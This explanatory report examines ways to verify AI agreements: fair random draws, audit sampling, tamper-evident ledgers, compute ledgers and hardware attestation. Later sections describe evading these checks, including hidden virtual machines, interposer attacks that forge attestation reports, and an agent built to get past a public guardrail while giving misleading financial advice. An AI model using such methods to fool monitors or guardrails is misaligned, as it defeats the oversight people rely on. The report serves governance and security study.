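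However, the laboratory that reveals last learns the result first. If it dislikes the result, it can stay silent and blame its network. The other laboratory must then give up or toss a new coin alone. If there is a new toss, the cheating laboratory has a second chance, so it gets the result it wants three times out of four. In a larger group that combines everyone's random numbers, three colluding members who reveal last can each choose whether to reveal or withhold their number, so they can pick from eight possible results.

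More rounds reduce this advantage but cannot remove it. *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) showed that if two parties always agree when both are honest, one of them can shift the chance of some result by at least 1/(8r + 2) in any protocol with r rounds of messages. That is about 1.2 percentage points for ten rounds and 0.12 for a hundred.

The proof uses each party's fallback, the bit it would output if the other side went silent at that moment. Before any messages are sent, the two fallbacks are independent. By the end they always match, so some messages must make them more likely to match. A cheat can exploit such a message by checking its own fallback. If the fallback is the bit it wants, the cheat sends one more message and then quits. Otherwise it quits at once. Cleve lists 4r + 1 strategies for quitting early and shows that their average bias is at least 1/(8r + 2),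 so at least one of them must have a bias that large.

Cleve also describes a protocol that tosses r coins and takes the majority. A party that goes silent affects only one toss, which rarely changes the majority. The bias is of order 1/√r. Cryptographers later found two-party protocols that reduce the bias to order 1/r, the lowest that Cleve's limit allows.

The limit also applies to larger groups. Beimel, Omri and Orlov state in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* that the bias is at least of order 1/r if half or more of the members can be malicious. A group with an honest majority can do better. Each member splits their number into shares, as with a threshold key, and hands them out before anyone reveals a number. If a member then goes silent, the others can reconstruct the missing number from the shares.

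Chattopadhyay, Ringach and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Coin Flipping, Leader Election, and Random Selection*, study what is possible without cryptography. They assume that an adversary with unlimited computing power controls the dishonest members, who send their messages last in every round. Under these conditions, no protocol can withstand half or more of the members being dishonest, but protocols can withstand a smaller share.

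One of the best protocols they list, by Uriel Feige, is simple enough to play in a room. Suppose 1,000 people, 200 of them dishonest, each choose one of ten bins, and only those in the emptiest bin stay in the game. The honest players choose at random, so about 80 land in each bin. The emptiest bin can't hold more than the average of 100 people, so only a little over 20 dishonest players can join it before it stops being the emptiest. Repeating this with the remaining players gives a fair chance of an honest leader, but not the near-certainty that rivals would want in an agreement.

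### Beacons and delays

With a random beacon, the users of a lottery don't have to generate the randomness themselves. One example is drand, which several independent organisations run together using a threshold signature. They sign the number of each round with their key shares, and the hash of the combined signature is the random value. Each round number has only one valid signature, which any large enough group of the signers will produce, so they can't choose between different values.

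The beacon stops if too few organisations sign, and any group large enough to reach the threshold can collude to secretly compute every future value. Two laboratories therefore need outsiders to run such a beacon if it is to solve their problem. If they ran it alone, a threshold of one would let each predict every value, and a threshold of two would let either stop the beacon.

Another approach uses a verifiable delay function, a calculation that takes a set time, say an hour, even on many computers at once, but whose result anyone can check quickly. The laboratories publish their random numbers before a ten-minute deadline and then feed them all into the function. The last to publish cannot know the result in time, so it gains nothing by staying silent. This avoids Cleve's limit by assuming that nobody can finish the hour's calculation in ten minutes, but a cheat with much faster hardware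 could. The laboratories must also agree on which numbers arrived before the deadline, and two parties who distrust each other may need a witness to do that.

### How large must a committee or a sample be?

A fair draw can still be unlucky. Suppose one-fifth of a large population is dishonest, which is the most that Algorand's security model allows for. A committee of 100 can tolerate 33 dishonest members on a network like the internet, so it fails if it gets 34 or more. The chance of exactly i dishonest members is

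```
C(100, i) × 0.2^i × 0.8^(100 − i)
```

where C(100, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of 100. Adding this up from i = 34 to i = 100 gives 0.00074, or about 1 in 1,360. That may be acceptable for a single decision, but a group that drew a new committee every day would expect a bad one about every four years. A committee of 500 fails if it has 167 or more dishonest members, and the same sum gives about 1 in 650 billion.

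Small groups do not get this protection. Suppose an agreement has 20 inspectors, four of them dishonest, and draws a committee of four that can tolerate one dishonest member. The chance of drawing two or more dishonest inspectors is 16%. All 20 voting could tolerate six, so it would be safer not to draw a committee.

A similar calculation applies to drawing records for inspection. If a laboratory has falsified a share p of its records, each random draw misses the false ones with probability 1 − p. The chance of finding at least one in k draws is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

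| Share of records falsified | 10 draws | 100 draws | 300 draws | 3,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

The number of draws an auditor needs hardly depends on the size of the log. If 1% of the records are false, 300 draws have a 95% chance of catching at least one, whether the log has a hundred thousand records or a billion. The formula assumes that the auditor always recognizes a false record on inspection. An auditor who spots only half of them needs about twice as many draws for the same chance.

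Counting records can also be misleading, because one record may describe a huge training run. In a log of a million lines, 300 draws would find a particular line only 0.03% of the time. The auditor can instead draw GPU-hours at random and inspect the jobs they belong to. If the laboratory used ten million GPU-hours, 300 draws would find a job of 96,000 GPU-hours 94% of the time. This works only if the laboratory recorded the job's size correctly and lied about something else, such as its purpose.

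These odds get much worse if the laboratory can influence the seed. A laboratory that falsifies 1% of its records has a 5% chance of escaping detection in 300 fair draws. If it can secretly try 20 seeds and use the best one, that chance rises to 63%.

### Choosing records, sites and inspectors

To prevent this, the laboratory must commit to its log before anyone knows the seed. On Monday, it could publish the log's Merkle root and number of records, and agree to use the beacon value from noon on Tuesday. Everyone then hashes that value with each number from 1 to 300 and converts each result into a position in the log. The laboratory opens the records at those positions with Merkle proofs. Anyone can repeat the calculation later to check that the auditor inspected the right records.

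Inspectors can use the same beacon to choose which data centres to visit. If they visit five of 50 declared data centres each quarter, they have a 34% chance of visiting one that hosts a forbidden run for a year. The beacon cannot select a data centre that the laboratory never declared.

A private draw makes it harder to bribe or threaten the chosen inspector before a visit. The inspector could still seek a bribe, because the proof that shows a laboratory who won the draw would also convince anyone who wanted to buy a favourable report. An agreement could reduce this risk by requiring several inspectors from different countries, or by requiring the visit to take place soon after the draw.

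These uses need only the randomness behind leader election, not an elected leader. So do plans to check AI workloads by rerunning a random sample, and training proofs that need a seed the developer cannot choose. A safety lead in a team of AI agents is appointed rather than elected. An elected leader would be useful mainly in the auditors' own record-keeping, to decide which auditor proposes tonight's root. A fixed rotation is usually enough for that, because a quorum checks every proposal.

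## What does a tamper-evident ledger prove?

A ledger is tamper-evident if nobody can change an old entry without leaving evidence. A laboratory that signs a Merkle root of its log every night partly achieves this, because each root fixes every record in that night's log. But a growing log also needs a link from one root to the next. Without one, the laboratory could drop a March record from the log it signs in April, and an auditor who held only the two roots could not detect the omission.

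### Chains, trees and dates

The simplest link is a hash chain. Each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so the latest hash depends on every earlier entry. If the laboratory changes entry 500, the hash stored in entry 501 no longer matches. Correcting the stored hash changes entry 501's own hash, so every later entry has to change too. But checking an old entry requires a lot of data. To confirm that entry 500 contributed to the latest hash in a chain of a million, an auditor needs all 999,500 entries after it.

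A Merkle log needs far less data. The Merkle proof for a single record is called an inclusion proof. The log also supports consistency proofs, which show that a newer version of the log contains every record in an older version, unchanged and in the same order.

Say the log had six records when the auditor last looked and has eight now. The laboratory sends the hashes covering records 1-4, 5-6 and 7-8. The auditor joins the first two and gets the old root. The auditor then joins the 5-6 hash to the 7-8 hash, and the 1-4 hash to the result, and gets the new root. Both roots are built from the same hashes for records 1 to 6, so those records cannot have changed unless somebody found a hash collision. In a log of a million records, the proof takes at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

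A ledger alone doesn't prove when a record was written, because the laboratory can write any date next to a root. The evidence for a date is that an outsider had the root by then. In 1995 the timestamping company Surety began printing a hash of its customers' records every week in the classified pages of The New York Times. To backdate a record, someone would have had to alter the copies in libraries. Publishing the hash establishes the latest time the record could have been written. Including a value from a random beacon in the record establishes the earliest, because nobody could have known that value before the beacon released it.

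### Certificate Transparency

The best-known working example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates that link websites to their encryption keys. Browsers trust many certificate authorities, and almost any of them can issue a certificate for any site. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar created more than 500 false certificates, and somebody used a false Google certificate to spy on users in Iran. DigiNotar had discovered the break-in weeks before the public did but did not disclose it.

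With Certificate Transparency, the authority sends each new certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed promise to include it, usually within 24 hours. The authority attaches these promises to the certificate, and browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject website certificates that lack them. Programs called monitors read the logs. According to transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency*, a website's owner can subscribe to a monitor to be notified of new certificates for its domain. In 2015 Google used the logs to find a certificate for google.com that an authority owned by Symantec had issued without permission.

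The logs help only if somebody reads them carefully. In 2024 and 2025 the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that Cloudflare operates, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare didn't notice them until September 2025.

Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* compares the deployed system with a simpler one that guarantees that every certificate is public and that everyone sees the same list. In the deployed system, browsers mostly check the signature on a log's promise to publish a certificate, not whether the log published it. One reason is privacy, since querying a log about a certificate would reveal which site the user was visiting. Requiring promises from at least two logs reduces the risk that a certificate is never published.

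Some certificates also never reach a log. Ristic (2026), in *The Certificate Transparency Visibility Gap*, points out that the Baseline Requirements, the main rulebook for issuing certificates, do not require logging. Authorities log website certificates because browsers would otherwise reject them. The IETF draft on Merkle Tree Certificates would make public logging part of the certificate itself. It also aims to keep logging practical as certificates expire sooner and signatures that resist quantum computers take up more space.

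### Two versions of one log

A consistency proof compares two roots that the same auditor has seen. It does not reveal a split view, in which an operator shows auditors in London and Geneva different logs, each of them append-only. But the operator then has to prevent the auditors from ever comparing roots. Once the logs differ in even one record, no later root can be consistent with both, so the auditors will discover the split the first time they compare.

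A-SIT, an Austrian centre for information security, describes several ways to make that comparison. In one, called gossip, users pass on what they have seen, either through a separate channel or along with their ordinary traffic. In another, independent witnesses make the comparison for everyone.

A witness needs to remember only the size and latest root of each log it follows. When the log grows, the operator sends the new root and a consistency proof. The witness signs the new root only if the proof is valid, so it never signs a root that contradicts one it signed before. Users accept only roots with enough witness signatures. If they require three signatures out of four and only one witness is dishonest, any two groups of signers share at least one honest witness, as with the four auditors, so the dishonest witness cannot help an operator split the log.

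Witnesses are cheap to run. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* describes several witnesses that the company offers as a courtesy to developers. One of them, meant for testing, updates its list of logs every three minutes and handles up to ten requests a second.

The checks don't show whether a mismatch came from fraud or an accident. In 2021 a single flipped bit, probably from a hardware fault, left one of DigiCert's certificate logs with a signed root that did not match its entries. DigiCert could not repair the log without contradicting a root it had already signed, so the log had to stop accepting new certificates.

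### When a blockchain is worth its cost

In a witnessed log, one operator chooses the entries and their order. It can refuse an entry or shut the log down, and the witnesses cannot take over. A blockchain does not depend on one operator, so if one participant stalls, others can add the next entries. The participants can also reject an entry that conflicts with an earlier one before it takes effect, which is how a payment system stops people from spending the same money twice.

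In exchange, every full participant has to receive, check and store every entry. If the log grows by a million 200-byte records a day, each full participant receives and stores another 200 megabytes a day, while a witness that checks the log once a day receives less than a kilobyte. An open blockchain adds the cost of mining or locked-up currency.

| | Witnessed log | Shared ledger with fixed members, such as PBFT | Open blockchain |
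|---|---|---|---|
| Who adds entries | One operator | The members, by quorum | Anyone with enough computing power or currency |
| What prevents two versions | Witness signatures | Overlapping quorums | An honest majority or supermajority of the resource |
| What happens if the writer stops | The log stops | The next leader takes over | Other participants continue |
| Who must store the entries | The operator and its auditors | Every member | Every full participant |

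A log of one company's own activity rarely needs a blockchain. The company is the only source of the entries, so if it stops writing, nobody else can continue the log. A shared ledger becomes useful when entries from different parties can conflict. For example, if companies under a common cap could trade GPU-hours, one might sell the same allowance to two buyers. A witnessed log would reveal the double sale afterwards, whereas a shared ledger could reject the second sale. Even then, a ledger run by a fixed list of members would be enough, unless the parties could not agree on who should be on the list.

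A company can also keep its log private and put only the root on an existing blockchain. The company pays for a small transaction, and outsiders get a reliable date for the root, though they still have to check that the company has not posted two conflicting roots.

### False entries and missing entries

An auditor who holds a record, its inclusion proof and a witnessed root from 1 March knows that the laboratory had written exactly those bytes by that date and has not changed them since. The auditor still cannot tell whether the record was true when written, or whether the laboratory left other records out. Adding more witnesses or moving the log to a blockchain solves neither problem.

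Committing to an entry early still makes lying riskier. If a laboratory records a false number in March and an electricity bill or a former employee contradicts it in June, the laboratory cannot change the number without detection.

Certificate Transparency suffers less from both problems. The log holds the certificate itself, so if an authority issues a false one, the entry is evidence against it. An authority gains little by leaving a certificate out of the logs, because the main browsers will reject that certificate. However, an entry about an AI workload only describes something that happened on a chip, and the chip can run the job whether or not anyone records it. A workload ledger therefore needs outside evidence, for example from the hardware, to check that its entries match real computation and to find unrecorded work.

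### Public logs for AI software

Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone, and Apple publishes a hash of every software release for them in an append-only public log. As with certificates, the user's device can refuse whatever is not in the log. Before sending a request, an iPhone gets a signed report of the software the server is running, and it sends nothing unless that software is logged. Apple therefore cannot run a special version for one customer without leaving a public trace, provided the hardware's report is accurate. The log doesn't show that the software is safe, but researchers can use it to see which releases to examine.

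Sigstore, an open-source signing service, does something similar for model files. A developer hashes a model's files and signs the list of hashes. Sigstore links the signature to an identity, such as an email address, and records the event in a public log. Anyone who downloads the model can check that the files are the ones the developer signed. The signature does not show how the developer trained the model or whether it contains a hidden flaw.

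An IETF working group called SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust, has designed a more general scheme. A supplier signs a statement about a product, such as a list of its components or the result of a test. A transparency service enters the statement in a log and returns a receipt, which anyone can check later without contacting the service. The service can apply rules about who may submit statements, but a receipt proves only that the statement is in the log.

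*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records, each containing the hash of the one before. The chain starts with a Merkle root of the training documents and continues through the model's weights and deployment to each answer the model gives. Sharif notes that Sigstore covers model files but not training data or outputs.

The draft's own example illustrates the false-input problem. Its training-data record has a field stating that every document is licensed and another stating that screening for poisoned documents flagged none. The issuer fills in and signs both fields, and the signature is valid even if they are wrong. The record for the weights contains the hash of the training-data record, but that hash does not prove that those documents produced the weights.

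Sharif's text is also an individual internet draft, which is far from a standard. Anyone can submit such a draft to the IETF, and "Standards Track" on its first page shows only what the author intends. The IETF says drafts should be cited only as work in progress. They last six months at most, and this version expired on 2 October 2026. The Merkle Tree Certificates draft is further along, since a working group has adopted it, but it isn't a standard either.

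### A ledger of AI compute

The compute ledger that Dean and Larsen proposed in November 2026 depends much more on what companies choose to record in it. It is meant to let a company prove to competitors and the public that it is slowing down. The company would sort its logged workloads by purpose, publish the totals (perhaps every two weeks), and have a third party audit them.

Each entry would give the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time window and the user or owner. The other fields depend on the type of work:

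| Type of work | Additional fields |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Code and datasets, the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents it started |
| Serving customers | Model, number of tokens, transcript, and whether the data feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | The same fields, plus any AI research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | Model, number of tokens, transcript, and the workloads under watch |

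Some customers have agreements under which the company keeps none of their data, so the ledger entries for their jobs would have no transcript. An auditor could see how many tokens (each roughly a word or part of one) such a job processed but could not read them.

Because the ledger should cover every GPU-hour, its total can reveal missing entries. A company with 10,000 chips has 3.36 million GPU-hours every two weeks. If the recorded jobs and idle time add up to only 3 million, the company has to explain the other 360,000. This check requires accurate figures for the company's chips and idle time, and it cannot reveal chips that the auditor does not know about.

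An hour on a fast chip also has to count for more than an hour on a slow one. If a company uses 100 hours of new chips for research and 100 hours of old chips for customers, research takes half of the chip-hours. But if each new chip does the work of three old ones, research takes three-quarters of the computation. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish the ratios they use to convert between chips.

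The hardest field to check is the purpose of the work. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities research if it helps make AI more capable at all, even if it also improves safety. AI systems and people would work together to classify the jobs. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that is not slowing down, capabilities research takes 64% of compute. They add 2% for customer traffic that feeds back into training, for a total of 66%.

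Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, argue that the boundary between capabilities research and other work is too fuzzy to classify every job correctly. They would rather label a harmless job as capabilities research than miss a real one, and they would ignore jobs that use little compute. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would be the most robust rule, but it would leave no room for compute-heavy safety research.

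Each public report would describe, for example, 30 projects from outside capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of that compute were falsely labelled, a fair draw would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If 1% were, the chance would be 26%. A reader would still have to recognize the false label from the company's own description.

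Dean and Larsen consider the baseline version of their method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. With additional auditing measures, they think the error could stay at about 6% even under that pressure. No company has yet tested this estimate in a real slowdown. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they write that they are not very confident in any particular detail.

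An error of that size would matter for the limits they have in mind. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capabilities, by a year. If the 6% means percentage points of total compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allowed.

Dean and Larsen rely partly on the law, because better cryptography would not correct a wrong label. They suggest that companies first put the reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later move them to documents that carry real liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect executives who might be liable to check their staff's records more carefully.

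In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says auditors have to confirm both that the compute they can see is doing what the company claims and that there is no other compute. A ledger mainly helps with the first task. A public record is also only part of Plan A, an earlier proposal for a deal between the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that data centres that train AI would have to enter basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database, and separately prove that they were running the code they claimed.

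Another way to deal with false labels is to make them unprofitable. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies devote a minimum share of compute, such as 25%, to safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that labeled capabilities research as safety research would then be paying for work that also benefited its rivals. Auditors would mainly have to check that the work was public, which is easier than judging its purpose. However, researchers might avoid using the company's most advanced code in experiments they had to publish, which could make the safety research less useful.

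Companies have begun to publish some of these numbers without a public ledger to support them. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports Anthropic's calculation that safety work took 6% of its AI research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations verify such figures. Those evaluators would have to decide for themselves whether the jobs counted in the 6% were safety research.

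## What does hardware attestation prove, and who must be trusted?

With remote attestation, the evidence about an AI job comes from the chip rather than the company's ledger. The processor records which software it starts and signs a report that a verifier can check from anywhere.

These reports usually come from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that is isolated from the machine's owner. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that a TEE separates the company that runs a chip, such as Microsoft, from the company that secures it, such as Intel, and from the customer who controls the data. Intel's older SGX protects a single application. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so most existing software can run in it unchanged. The processor encrypts the virtual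 machine's memory. The machine's owner can still shut the virtual machine down but should not be able to read or alter its contents.

### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose an auditor wants to test a laboratory's model with questions that the laboratory must not see. The two agree on a testing program that reveals only the final score. The auditor sends the encrypted questions and will release the key only to a machine running that program.

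The manufacturer first puts a unique secret key into each chip at the factory. The vendor signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. In practice, chips use a chain of several keys that leads back to a root key the vendor publishes.

When the virtual machine starts, it goes through a measured boot. A protected register holds a running value, and each piece of software updates it with a hash of the next piece before handing over control:

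```
new value = H(old value, H(next piece))
```

Software can update this value but cannot reset it while the machine is running. A malicious piece is therefore recorded before it can do any harm. If the laboratory changes one line of the testing program, or loads the same pieces in a different order, the final value is different.

The auditor now sends a fresh random number, called a nonce. The chip signs a report that contains the nonce, the measurements, the firmware version and settings such as whether debugging is on. Without the nonce, the laboratory could save a genuine report in March and send it again in June, after replacing the software. The testing program also creates a new encryption key pair inside the virtual machine and puts a hash of the public key in the report.

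The auditor checks that the certificates lead back to the vendor's root key, that the vendor has not revoked them, and that the signature and nonce are correct. The auditor then compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that the approved software should produce. To calculate these independently, the auditor has to build the program from its source code and get exactly the same file as the laboratory. Such reproducible builds are still uncommon, according to Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit.

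If everything matches, the auditor uses the public key from the report to encrypt the key that decrypts the questions. The private key never leaves the virtual machine, so nobody else should be able to open the questions.

The chip can also sign the program's result. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a public program f that takes a public input x and a secret input s, such as a model's weights, and produces an output r = f(x, s). The program puts the hash of x and r in the report next to its own measurement. Anyone with x and r can then check that this program produced r from x, while s stays secret.

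### Adding the GPUs

AI models run mostly on GPUs, which have their own memory outside the CPU's protected area. Intel (2026) documents a way to attest the CPU and GPU together on servers with NVIDIA's H100 or B200 chips. A GPU relies on a protected virtual machine on the CPU to control the data going in and out, so it is not a complete TEE on its own. The GPU and the virtual machine exchange keys and encrypt everything that passes between them.

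A program in the virtual machine collects one report from the CPU and one from each GPU and sends them to an Intel service. Intel checks the CPU's report and forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's service compares each GPU's firmware and driver with reference values NVIDIA has published, then returns a signed verdict. Intel checks the signature and includes the verdict in its own signed statement, so the verifier receives a single document.

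Intel's sample statement gives each GPU's identity number and driver version, and confirms that debugging is off, the nonce matches and the certificates are valid. One request can cover eight GPUs, so a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would need at least 1,250 requests.

This arrangement gives NVIDIA a lot of control. If its service is down, Intel issues no statement. Customers can check GPU reports on their own machines, but they still need NVIDIA's reference values and certificate records. The GPU's protection is also hard for outsiders to study. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece the design together from scattered sources because NVIDIA has published no full specification, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes the system as proprietary and highly complex.

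### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report shows the auditor that a chip with a certified key started specific software with specific settings. The auditor still has to decide whether that software is safe. If the testing program has a bug that leaks the questions, the chip will produce a valid report anyway.

The measurements may also be incomplete. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security firm Trail of Bits, which found that this was a major source of weaknesses. If a setting that turns logging off is not part of the measurement, a machine that logs and one that doesn't will produce identical reports. Even a complete measurement describes only the software at launch, and an attacker who later exploits a flaw in the operating system can change what is running.

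An attestation report doesn't show where the machine is, either. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a client checks a report from a legitimate server but then sends its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. WhatsApp's system was among those affected.

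For an agreement between laboratories, the most serious gap in attestation is that it doesn't cover everything else a laboratory is running. The same physical server can host a second virtual machine that trains a forbidden model, and neither virtual machine can detect the other. Gloria Z calculates the possible scale for a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the laboratory diverted 1% of that capacity, it would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, in under four months. The laboratory could also own a building full of chips that have never produced an attestation.

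### Who could forge a report?

| Who | What the verifier relies on them to do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Isolate protected memory and measure software correctly | A flaw or backdoor exposes the memory |
| Manufacturer | Build the chip as designed and install its key | Someone alters the chip or copies the key |
| Key custodian | Certify only keys inside genuine chips | Someone certifies a key that is not in any chip |
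| Firmware authors | Record and report measurements honestly | A bug lets the owner change them |
| Verification service | Apply the right reference values | It approves a report that it should reject |
| Operator of the building | Keep attackers away from the hardware | The operator is the attacker |

Whoever holds the keys has the most power. As Gloria Z explains, anyone who can use a chip's key, or certify a new one, can produce valid reports about any software without owning the chip. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so a Chinese laboratory that relied on their certificates would have to trust that the US government had not obtained the keys. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, suggests that a government could legally force a vendor to hand over key material and forbid it from telling anyone.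 The engineer calls this speculative, but an outsider has no way to rule it out.

### Attestation in AI services

The largest AI services that use attestation are designed for privacy. One is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which has a public log of its server software. Apple also designs the chips and runs the servers, so users rely on one company for most of the roles in the table. Google's Private AI Compute takes a similar approach on Google's own AI chips. In June 2025 Anthropic published a design for confidential inference, developed with the security firm Pattern Labs, that would use trusted virtual machines to protect customers' data and model weights.

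Gloria Z sees these services as a starting point for AI oversight. The customer's device checks the server's report and then opens an encrypted channel to the TEE. An auditor could make the same check without seeing any customer's messages, and could require the attested software to include a safety filter and a log.

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes an early experiment in applying attestation to training, a prototype by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security. The prototype uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers, to measure the machine's software. The TPM then signs a record linking the training code and data to the resulting weights, so a developer who secretly added data would get a record with a different hash.

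The prototype worked only for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and only with public data on Microsoft's Azure cloud. No outside party had audited it. Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. But they also say the project had not yet addressed poisoned data, which is one way to plant a backdoor. The record can show which data went in, but somebody still has to examine it.

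*Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl and colleagues (2025), uses a TEE for safety tests. According to Jin and colleagues, this lets users confirm that the model they are talking to passed an audit. A TEE can also hide the auditor's questions from the developer and the developer's weights from the auditor. FAR.AI's report *AViD Workshop 2026*, on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes this secrecy as a way to let outside evaluators test models more thoroughly, even with classified questions.

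### Proof-of-Guardrail

An audit has to be repeated whenever the model changes. Jin and colleagues instead attest to a guardrail, a program that checks an AI agent's inputs and responses and blocks unsafe ones. The developer runs a public guardrail in a TEE and then loads the private agent inside it. With each response, the user can get a signed report showing that the guardrail ran.

They tried this with agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They simulated cheating by changing the guardrail's code, the signed report or the response, and the checks caught all 210 attempts. Running inside the TEE made the agent and guardrail 25% to 38% slower. Producing a report took about 100 milliseconds and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent, mainly because the enclave needed much more memory.

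Jin and colleagues warn against treating this as proof of safety. In their tests, the guardrail Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. A user could therefore receive a valid proof with an unsafe answer the guardrail missed. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and design an agent to get past it. Their example is a financial news agent that gives misleading advice and attaches a valid proof.

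The measurement does not cover the agent, so a flaw in the surrounding program might let the agent bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only text prompts, not executable code. The experiment also called outside services for the language models, and users have to decide whether to trust those services. Because few users can judge a guardrail from its code, Jin and colleagues recommend that users ask for guardrails that independent researchers have tested and recommended.

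### Cheap attacks on expensive chips

A TEE protects its signing keys from software on the same machine, but data has to travel between the processor and memory chips outside it. In 2025, three attacks exploited this by placing a small device, called an interposer, between the processor and its memory. Other attacks followed in 2026.

| Attack | Access needed | Cost of equipment | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
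| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical | Under €50 | Memory protection in Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of Intel SGX's attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical, plus control of the server's software | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of Intel's attestation keys and of data in AMD SEV-SNP |
| Fabricked (2026) | Control of the server's software | None | Memory protection and attestation in AMD SEV-SNP |
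| DDRop (2026) | Brief physical access, plus control of the server's software | $159 | Assurance that memory is up to date, and Intel TDX's attestation |

Battering RAM, an attack that KU Leuven researchers helped develop, extracted sensitive information from highly protected cloud servers, according to the university. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that a second attack, WireTap, needed only second-hand electronics. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, then did the same on current servers with newer memory. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such attacks at around $170,000.

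An attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign a report about any software, and the report will pass every check. Chuang and colleagues also defeated the combined CPU and GPU check. They took a genuine NVIDIA GPU report from another computer, presented it as their own, and ran AI workloads without protection. This worked because only the CPU report, which they had forged, linked the GPU report to their machine.

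In September 2026, researchers disclosed DDRop, an attack that works without stealing a key. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares encrypted memory to a locked notebook with no dates or page numbers. If someone prevents a new line from being written, the reader sees the old one and can't tell that it is out of date. The researchers used this on Intel TDX to give a virtual machine they controlled the measurement of a trusted one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, and that earlier ones could only read data.

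The chip makers mostly replied that their products were never meant to resist such attacks. Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM were out of scope, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. AMD plans no fix for TEE.fail, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies gave the same answer to DDRop, and that a simple software patch cannot solve the problem. Intel recommends a stronger memory mode against attacks like Battering RAM, but De Meulemeester and colleagues could still forge their own machine's measurement with that mode on.

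AMD responded differently to Fabricked because the attack needs no physical access. It worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, and AMD issued firmware updates. Auditors therefore have to check the firmware version in each attestation report and reject any report that lists an old version.

The vendors' position makes sense for an ordinary cloud customer. Large cloud companies have guards, cameras and locked cages, and they could lose many customers if a technician were caught tampering with a server. But Intel also tells customers that they should understand how the machines they trust are physically protected. In an agreement between rival laboratories, each laboratory guards its own machines, so the laboratory under inspection has the best chance to tamper with the hardware.

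### Is attestation good enough for an AI agreement?

Gloria Z argues that it could be, with several more years of work. The main chip makers already support TEEs, and companies have a commercial reason to improve them because customers want privacy. A government could check for misuse without reading people's conversations by requiring every request to pass through an attested safety filter, which would send suspicious ones to another private system for a decision. She thinks most known weaknesses are fixable and that the opacity of the hardware is the biggest problem.

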